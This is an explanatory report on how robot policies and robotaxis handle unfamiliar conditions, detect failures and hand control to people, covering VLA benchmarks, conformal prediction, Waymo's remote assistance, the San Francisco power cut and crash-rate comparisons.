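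Xiao and colleagues also trained a separate copy of π0.5 on the four changes in the second row of the combinations table. Its robustness score rose by 31.8 points in scenarios it had not practised. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which changes one thing at a time, raised the score by only 10.9 points even though it used more demonstrations. Practising with the disturbances together evidently helps much more than practising with each one separately. But the test used the same four kinds of change as the training, so it can't show how the robot would cope with a different combination.

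General improvements in models and training data have helped most with changes that affect the images but not the movements the task needs, such as changes in lighting, textures, image noise and, more recently, camera position. Policies also seem to be getting better at handling changed starting poses, although NEO-VLA still lost about a quarter of its success. Failures have been harder to fix when the robot has to move differently because an object has moved, the goal has changed or the task combines skills in a new way. Targeted demonstrations can fix many of these failures, but someone has to know the weakness in advance and collect the data, which a household robot's maker can't do for every possible kitchen arrangement.

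### Results from real robots

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) looked for similar habits in a real robot arm. In one scenario, the arm learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres, from 16 demonstrations of each. The researchers then told it to rotate the banana. They scored each attempt out of three, with one point each for handling the right object, performing the right action and completing the task.

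| Model | Trained pairs of action and object | Actions swapped between objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |

The score of 38.2% overstates how well π0.5 performed. A robot that always went to the right object and then did the wrong thing would score 33.3%, because reaching the object earns one of the three points. π0.5 did roughly that, usually finding the banana and then moving it back, as it had in training.

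The demonstrations always paired the banana with the same action, so the robot could get the training examples right without using the verb in the instruction. Tsagkas and colleagues argue that larger datasets and models can't practically solve this problem, but their experiment doesn't establish that because it used very little data and never showed the same action on different objects.

Their own model, w²VLA, processes an object's location separately from the action. During training, the researchers hid the detailed visual features half the time so that the model could not rely on the object's appearance to choose the action. In one scenario, the score with swapped actions was 94.4%, but it fell to 58.3% when they did not hide these features and to 55.6% when the model processed the action before the location.

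However, a remedy for one kind of shift can make another worse. The same design made w²VLA extremely sensitive to the camera's position. On LIBERO-Plus, its success dropped from 88.6% to 9.8% when the external camera moved, even though the researchers had given it the exact location of the objects in each image. The model had learned which movement goes with each position in the image, and that relationship changes when the camera moves.

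Fan and colleagues also tested NEO-VLA on a real robot on three tasks, including placing a tennis ball on a can. Half of the trials used conditions outside the training data. NEO-VLA succeeded in 12, 17 and 13 of the 20 trials for each task, compared with 10, 14 and 13 for π0.5. Fan and colleagues did not report familiar and unfamiliar trials separately. Each task had only ten familiar trials, so at least 12 of NEO-VLA's 42 successes came from the 30 unfamiliar ones, where its success rate could have been anywhere from 40 to 100%.

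Giving a robot less visual information can also help. In *See What Matters*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a network to select a few important points in each image and discarded more than 90% of the visual data. On a real robot, this raised success in unfamiliar conditions by 28.6% over the base model, possibly because the policy had fewer irrelevant background details to depend on.

### When a person enters the scene

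None of the simulated tests above includes a person, and neither Fan and colleagues nor Tsagkas and colleagues describe trials in which someone interfered with the real robot. The closest evidence is from *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance, one at a time. The models succeeded in 79 to 97% of normal attempts and in 40 to 63% of disturbed ones.

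People could easily cause several of these disturbances. The examples in the middle column are illustrations and were not part of the tests.

| Disturbance | How a person might cause it | Share of normal success kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the view blocked | Leaning across the table | 33% |
| Distracting words in the instruction | Talking to someone else nearby | 49% |
| Changed motion of objects | Nudging a cup | 70% |
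| Irrelevant object added | Putting down a phone | 78% |

Of the 22 disturbances, blocked camera views reduced performance the most, and people working close to a robot will often block its cameras. The effect of distracting words varied widely between models. Five of the models kept about 60 to 73% of their normal success rate, while OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA almost always failed, even at the mildest level.

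When Chen and colleagues delayed the robot's commands, the models also did worse, keeping only 48% of their normal success on average. The simulated objects did not react to the delay, but a person in a handover may pull harder or let go, so the same delay could have further effects.

Someone who sees the gripper heading for the wrong place may also help by moving the mug towards it, and a robot that notices could finish the task sooner. A VLA trained on recordings of people steering a robot with no one else involved has few examples of such help. If it carries out a long plan without taking new pictures, it may continue towards where the mug was before the person moved it. The scores for moved objects on LIBERO-PRO suggest that even new pictures would not always prevent this, and people who share a table with a robot will often move objects.

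## Detecting trouble and passing control to a person

Training can't cover every kitchen and every partner, so a robot will sometimes need help from a person. It has to detect the trouble, decide whether to stop or ask, send a message the person can understand, get a useful reply, and resume the task. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

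A robot bringing someone a bowl of soup could fail at any step. It may not detect that its grip is slipping, or it may detect the slip and carry on. Its message may report an error without mentioning the bowl. The person may be out of the room or may misjudge the problem. After the person straightens the bowl, the robot may continue as if nobody had touched it.

### Scoring how unusual a situation is

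One way to detect trouble is to measure how far the current situation is from those in which the robot worked normally. The measurement can use the camera images or the policy's internal state, the long list of numbers that the network computes on the way from images to movements. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the current list of numbers, μ is their average in normal operation, and Σ describes how much each number varies and how they vary together. Suppose a robot's grip force averages 5 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, and its hand speed averages 20 centimetres a second with a standard deviation of 5. If the two vary independently, a reading of 8 newtons and 25 centimetres a second is 3 and 1 standard deviations above average, so D = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2.

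*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines such a distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree where they overlap in time. It needs no recordings of failures, so it takes little work to set up.

An unusual situation does not always make a robot fail. A new tablecloth, for example, may change the robot's internal state a great deal without affecting its grip. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains a small network on internal states from both successful and failed attempts to output a failure score. When vision-language-action models (VLAs) failed at different tasks, their internal states tended to end up in the same region, so a detector trained on some tasks may work on others.

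### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold for confidence scores. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies it to ambiguous instructions, such as telling a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every action whose score reaches the threshold. If it keeps exactly one, it carries that action out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

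To set the threshold, developers collect N past cases in which they know the right action, record the model's confidence in that action in each case, and rank these confidences from highest to lowest. To limit the probability that the set of kept actions leaves out the right one to at most ε, they set the threshold to the confidence at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

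Suppose there are nine past cases and ε is 0.2, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The ranked confidences are

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55, **0.40**, 0.20

and the threshold is 0.40. For "put the bowl in the microwave", the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.43 to the metal one. Both pass, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. For "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", the model gives 0.90 to the plastic bowl, and the robot goes ahead.

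The method works even if the model's confidences are poor estimates of probability. If the new case resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten cases are ranked by the model's confidence in the right action. In eight of those places the confidence is at least 0.40, so the robot keeps the right action in its set at least 80% of the time. With a bad model, the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions.

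Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about completing the task by assuming that the person always answers correctly. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it may not hold in a particular kitchen.

Failure detectors use the method a little differently. SAFE's threshold changes over the course of a task, and its developers set it so that a successful attempt's score stays below it throughout with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This limits false alarms to 10% of successful attempts but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the same standard.

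### Why the guarantee weakens

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means swapping the new case with an old one would not change any of the probabilities. A new owner or a moved camera breaks this. In an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, the model might mistake metal for plastic and give 0.75 to the wrong bowl and 0.15 to the right one. Only the wrong bowl passes the threshold, so the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking.

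The possible loss depends on how different the new conditions are. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the known limit that the guarantee can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two conditions. If it is 0.15, a guarantee of 80% could fall to 65%. Estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the underlying probabilities, and a robot's makers rarely know them.

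Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the problem by giving each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The loss is then at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is how much the probabilities change when the new case swaps places with case i. Giving recent cases more weight keeps the loss small if conditions drift slowly. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But a robot on its first morning in a new flat has no recent cases from that flat.

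### How well recent detectors work

SAFE was tested on three VLAs in simulation. On average, it scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 81 to 82% of the time on familiar tasks and 77 to 78% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. This measure uses the highest score at any point in the attempt, so an alarm that comes after the failure still gets full credit.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on what happens before a failure, because later moments would teach it to recognise failed attempts rather than what leads to them. The table shows the average percentage of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged attempts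 at random from the start would score 20%.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to past failures and successes | 71 | 16 | 43 | 20 |
| SAFE | 63 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| VLA-TuG | 68 | 39 | 48 | 26 |

In simulation, the distance method was the best of the three on familiar tasks but worse than random when the robot needed a new skill. VLA-TuG did better in that case, but on the real robot neither learned detector did much better than random on a new task. Detectors thus tend to lose accuracy under the same conditions that make the robot more likely to fail.

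Podolinsky and colleagues also set thresholds that limit both false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which the method produced a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of those runs, depending on how strict it was, compared with at most 21% for the other calibration methods. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, their method produced no threshold because the detector could not meet the targets. This is inconvenient for a developer, but better than getting a threshold that wrongly appears to meet them.

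These figures don't show how many seconds of warning a person would get, and an alarm at the moment of failure counts as being in time. VLA-TuG updates its score every 0.4 seconds in simulation, which is fast enough for software to pause the arm, but a person may need much longer to understand what is wrong. The timing of each failure is also uncertain, because an AI model, Gemini, judged from the videos when it began.

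The meaning of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. If a robot fails in a share π of its attempts, and the detector flags a share t of failures and a share f of successes, then

P(failure | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of a robot's failures and 10% of its successes. If the robot fails half the time, 89% of alarms are real. If it fails one time in ten, 47% are real, and if it fails one time in fifty, only 14% are. As the robot improves, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are therefore false, and its owner may learn to ignore them.

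Even a detector with no false alarms could make a busy robot tiring to live with. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If it worked around the clock and asked a person about each mistake, it would ask a question about every 14 minutes.

### Deciding whether to ask

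A robot that has detected a failure can try its own repair or ask someone what went wrong. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate which is cheaper. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 because someone has to undo it and start again, and a question costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, gives no useful information 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

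- acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p
- asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, is about 0.59. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, since its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. One that is right 80% of the time should act. If a question adds only 1 to the loss, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

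The six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this logic. They asked about as often when the penalty for a question was low as when it was four times as high. Whether they diagnosed a failure could also depend on the layout of the prompt. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last place to first reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100% of cases to 0–6%. A developer should therefore base the decision to ask on the robot's measured accuracy rather than the model's stated confidence.

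Sometimes a robot can find the cause of a failure without interrupting anyone. When an object slipped from the gripper, a classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force measurements but at most 55% of the time from camera images. Four of the six models diagnosed failures better than a fixed guess only after they received the force data as a few lines of text. Pathak and Krishna chose causes that cameras can't see, such as a heavier object or weaker grip, so the gap between force and camera data may be smaller for everyday failures.

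Models can also ask for clarification too rarely while a task is still going well. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper described which piece to place, and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in only 6% of turns with images and 9% of turns with text. These questions were too rare to show whether the model asked at the right moments.

### Attention and takeover

Many cars have partial automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at any time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising leads to attention fatigue, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Both problems can get worse as the system improves, because the driver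 has less to do and sees fewer mistakes.

To take over, the driver has to look up, work out what the other cars are doing, choose a response and carry it out. This might take five seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres. A quick takeover can still be a poor one, since a startled driver can grab the wheel and swerve into the next lane.

People may also keep habits they formed while the machine was in control, as the drivers in Shirado and colleagues' experiments did after losing automatic steering. Those drivers learned of the change between rounds, but a driver who gets control back mid-manoeuvre has far less time to adjust.

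Supervisors could save their attention for risky moments if they knew when a robot was likely to fail. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) reports that people who saw a robot's estimated success rate for a task predicted the outcome correctly only 61.9% of the time. No other information the researchers tried significantly improved predictions.

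### Help from a distance

Driverless taxi companies avoid the monotony of constant supervision by having staff respond only when a car requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They respond to requests but do not drive, and the car can reject their advice. The median one-way delay is about 0.15 seconds to US centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad.

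The disadvantage is that an assistant joins in the middle of a situation and has to understand it quickly from a screen. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

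The car acted correctly until it received help. It had correctly detected that the situation might be dangerous and asked a clear question, but it then followed a wrong answer, even though it was able to reject bad advice. A system could guard against this by asking a second assistant whenever a reply would permit something dangerous, though that would double the work for those questions.

Outsiders can't tell how much driverless cars depend on help from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

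### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) states in a filing with California's utilities regulator that some lights were out by noon, but requests rose well above normal only at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, some cars waited at intersections, and Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

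A small increase in requests can cause long delays once staff are fully occupied. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer two questions a minute from cars. Together they can answer 40, so they can keep up with 36 questions a minute. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest send no more than 40 questions a minute.

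Seventy assistants may be enough for 3,000 cars that need help at different times, but the power cut led hundreds of cars to send the same question on the same evening. In Pathak and Krishna's terms, the cost of a question rose with every car in the queue, but the cars kept sending requests as if it had not changed. Each request could make sense for the car that sent it and still add to the traffic jam.

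In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. In Fortune (2025), the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

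Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and said that slow replies had added to congestion "in some cases". Its later filing reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had driven. If all of these stops had happened at dark signals, the rate would have been at most 23 per 100 crossings. The true rate is lower because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, but neither account gives it.

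SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since some cars stopped more than once. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve matches the filing, in which the car drove on by itself after just over 96% of stops.

The two sides differ more over the consequences. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a March 2026 hearing that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At the same hearing, the head of the city's emergency department said that problems with the cars began almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with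 Waymo's description of the first few hours.

Waymo presented the suspension of rides as its own decision, while the mayor said he had asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Both may be true. Waymo's explanation of the backlog is plausible, and the city's account doesn't contradict it, but the company at first understated the harm. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

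Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. It can also tell its whole fleet at once that an area has lost power, so the cars ask less often. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a fire would raise different questions and might cut the connection to the assistants. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the December power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

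### Stopping and starting again

Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car that can't reach an assistant will typically pull over. That is reasonably safe if there is room at the side of the road and the car can get there without help. Smith argues that a car that instead pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state, and that regulators should arguably classify it as still needing a person ready to take over.

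Stopping can be even harder for a robot with legs. An industrial arm bolted to the floor halts when someone presses the emergency button and cuts the power. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto someone. Engineers therefore often have the robot first move to a neutral pose, such as standing with its arms at its sides. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out that this can also be risky if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people. For example, a humanoid helping to carry a table would drop its end if it lowered its arms.

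Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens used simulations to work out when a humanoid robot can stop safely. Their monitor, PRISM, warns an operator when the robot may no longer be able to stop safely. The warning is most useful before any fault occurs, because the robot can then avoid a position where neither continuing nor stopping is safe.

Resuming the policy also carries risks. After a person has moved an object or the robot's arm, the policy may face a situation its training never covered, and small errors can start to compound again. In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstrations, the detector raised an alarm before a simulated robot put a bowl in the wrong compartment. The system paused the policy, moved the gripper towards the correct compartment and let the policy continue, and the robot succeeded. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work.

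The robot should also recheck the scene before it moves, because a correct answer can become outdated while the robot waits. A car that has waited several minutes for permission to cross a junction may find a pedestrian in front of it when the reply arrives.

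## What robotaxis show about coordination on public roads

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, probably have a longer record of coordinating with strangers than any other kind of robot. Every few seconds a robotaxi meets someone new, such as a driver who wants to merge, a pedestrian at the kerb or a police officer directing traffic. It has not practised with any of them, so every trip tests zero-shot coordination.

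Most of the public record concerns Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive without a person at the wheel. Other companies disclose much less. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Tesla redacts almost everything important from its US crash reports. The Chinese service Apollo Go had driven over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but China's government releases no crash data.

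### Making crashes comparable

Until 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while ordinary drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the two records comparable in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They started with the reports that companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024.

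| What the researchers kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| All records | 1,692 |
| One record per incident | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Crashes of Waymo cars | 89 |
| Crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

The fourth row depends on the researchers' judgement. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the result less favourable to Waymo.

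Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in this period, so 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both figures exclude freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

Waymo's rate depends heavily on the filter. If the researchers had counted all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 crashes. Across all companies, 16% of the discarded crashes have recorded police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo, and all of those crashes belonged in the count, the count would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

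### What 64 crashes can establish

A count of 64 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is roughly

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/900,509))

where 900,509 is the number of human crashes. That number is so large that almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64. The ratio is 0.316, and the exponential term multiplies or divides it by 1.28, which gives a range from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's true rate was therefore probably 60 to 75% below the human rate, assuming the filter was right.

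The results for individual cities are much less certain. The last column below applies the same formula to the crash counts and mileages that Teoh and colleagues report for each city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66 to 83% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4 to 56% lower |
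| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 36 to 87% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | A quarter of the human rate to four times it |

The formula is rough for the small counts in Los Angeles and Austin, and we can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes more from the human crash rates than from Waymo's. The human rate for San Francisco covers a wide region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. The human rate in Phoenix is raised by Arizona's lower reporting threshold, which is $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California.

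Nobody died in a crash involving a robotaxi in these reports, but 50 million miles is too few to conclude much from this. Human drivers in the study had one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over their mileage, with a 33% chance of having none.

Waymo's own figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (about 182 instead of 1,023) and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. Its counts come from public crash reports, so other researchers can check them.

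The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that people would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies the human rate by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower human figure, so the reduction looks real even though its exact size is uncertain.

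Some of the reduction in injuries is also unrelated to driving skill, because nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty.

### Who runs into whom

Understanding AI reviewed the reports of 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. Each crash caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
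| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Others crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

One of these crashes was fatal. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw the rider into the path of another car.

A car that avoids most other kinds of crash will have a high share of rear-end collisions even if it brakes normally, so the fact that 48 of the 78 crashes came from behind does not show that the cars brake in ways that surprise people. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up about half of the cars' injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. But the cars had only 88 of these collisions, while human drivers would have been expected to have 169. The difference was larger at intersections,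 where the cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404.

Although the figures for rear-end collisions are 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers, a Waymo is probably hit from behind about as often as an average driver. The human figure counts both vehicles in each collision, so the driver would have been the one in front in about 85 of the 169 cases. Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. In crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues found 2 cases of this and 13 in which the Waymo was in front. Most of the 88 are therefore probably cases where someone else hit the Waymo.

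Counting all crashes worth reporting to the police, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than human-driven cars, with a confidence interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. A car that braked as people do should be hit from behind about as often as they are, since the driver behind usually makes the mistake. Neither set of figures shows an excess of these collisions. But if a car caused some collisions by stopping oddly and prevented just as many by driving smoothly, the total would be the same.

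### Unexpected caution

The Waymo's choice of when to slow down could have mattered in 23 of the 48 rear-end collisions. The Waymo was moving in 13 of these, yielding to someone in 6, and picking up or dropping off a passenger in 4. In 24 of the other 25 collisions, it was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped, and in the remaining one it was in a line of stopped cars.

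A few reports suggest phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. One Waymo stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, but there may not have been one. Another began to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and the company did not explain why. In Phoenix, a car ran into a Waymo that had braked for a dog, possibly because the driver had no time to react. The company writes these reports itself and rarely states what the driver behind could see.

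Recordings of vehicles' paths would better test whether caution causes collisions. Researchers could compare how people follow robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same speed on the same street. If people had to brake harder behind a robotaxi, especially when it had slowed for no visible reason, its caution would be adding risk. Following distance alone would be ambiguous, since people may leave more room because they distrust the car or less because they find it predictable.

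The clearest mistakes in the crash reports are stops in bad places. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After a little over two minutes, a fifth driver tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in it complained of back pain.

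The Waymo caused this crash by stopping, without touching anyone. Stopping is a reasonable response when a car has only its own movements to control, but on a freeway every driver behind has to react to the stop, and each depends on the others to react safely.

No simple rule about whether a robotaxi should stay stopped after a collision fits every case. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi made the opposite mistake. After another vehicle knocked a woman into its path, the robotaxi stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Making a car less likely to move after a collision reduces the risk of dragging someone but increases the risk of keeping them pinned.

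The law alone doesn't determine where a car should stop, either. Human taxi drivers often stop where the rules forbid it, and other drivers expect them to. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether it was lawful to stop in a place, or ask instead "would a taxi stop here?" The second question is about convention, in the sense used earlier.

### Do people take advantage of cars that yield?

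In laboratory games, many people exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate. On the road, they could exploit a robotaxi by cutting in front of it or stepping off the kerb, confident that it will brake. If enough people did this, a robotaxi might barely be able to get through a busy street.

Crash reports are a poor source of evidence on this behaviour, because when it succeeds the car stops and nobody files a report. Some people in the 78 crashes broke the rules. In Palo Alto, a cyclist rode into a crossing against a red light and hit a Waymo that had stopped there to yield. Three drivers turned left across a Waymo's path. But people do such things in front of human drivers too, and nothing in the reports suggests that these people were counting on the car to give way.

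An SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently singling it out. This looks like hostility rather than exploitation, since a driver exploiting a cautious car wants to avoid a collision.

A proper test would measure the smallest gap that people accept in front of a robotaxi and in front of the same model with a driver visible at the wheel. It would also need to follow the same neighbourhood for months, because people have to learn that the cars yield before they can take advantage of it. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, which suggests that any such habit has not yet caused many injuries. Any harm from it is more likely to be lost time.

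### Closed lanes and police cars

The crash record contains little evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars have most visibly failed to cope with a change in their surroundings. Road construction is a form of environment shift that also puts people in the road. A crew can turn an open lane into a work zone overnight with a few signs and cones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
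| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall its freeway-capable cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway rides with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
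| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

In its filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception, while one that recognises it but swerves into it to avoid something else needs different priorities. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near a lane merge.

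The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo owns them all, so it could send out the remedy as a software update, and every car able to drive without a person had it by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

The incidents nevertheless resumed on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but that three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones three days later.

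Another incident on 6 November was partly a failure to understand other drivers. Highway patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Footage shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. There was no barrier or sign. Human drivers work out what the police want from how the patrol cars move, but a car that treats them as slow traffic will try to pass.

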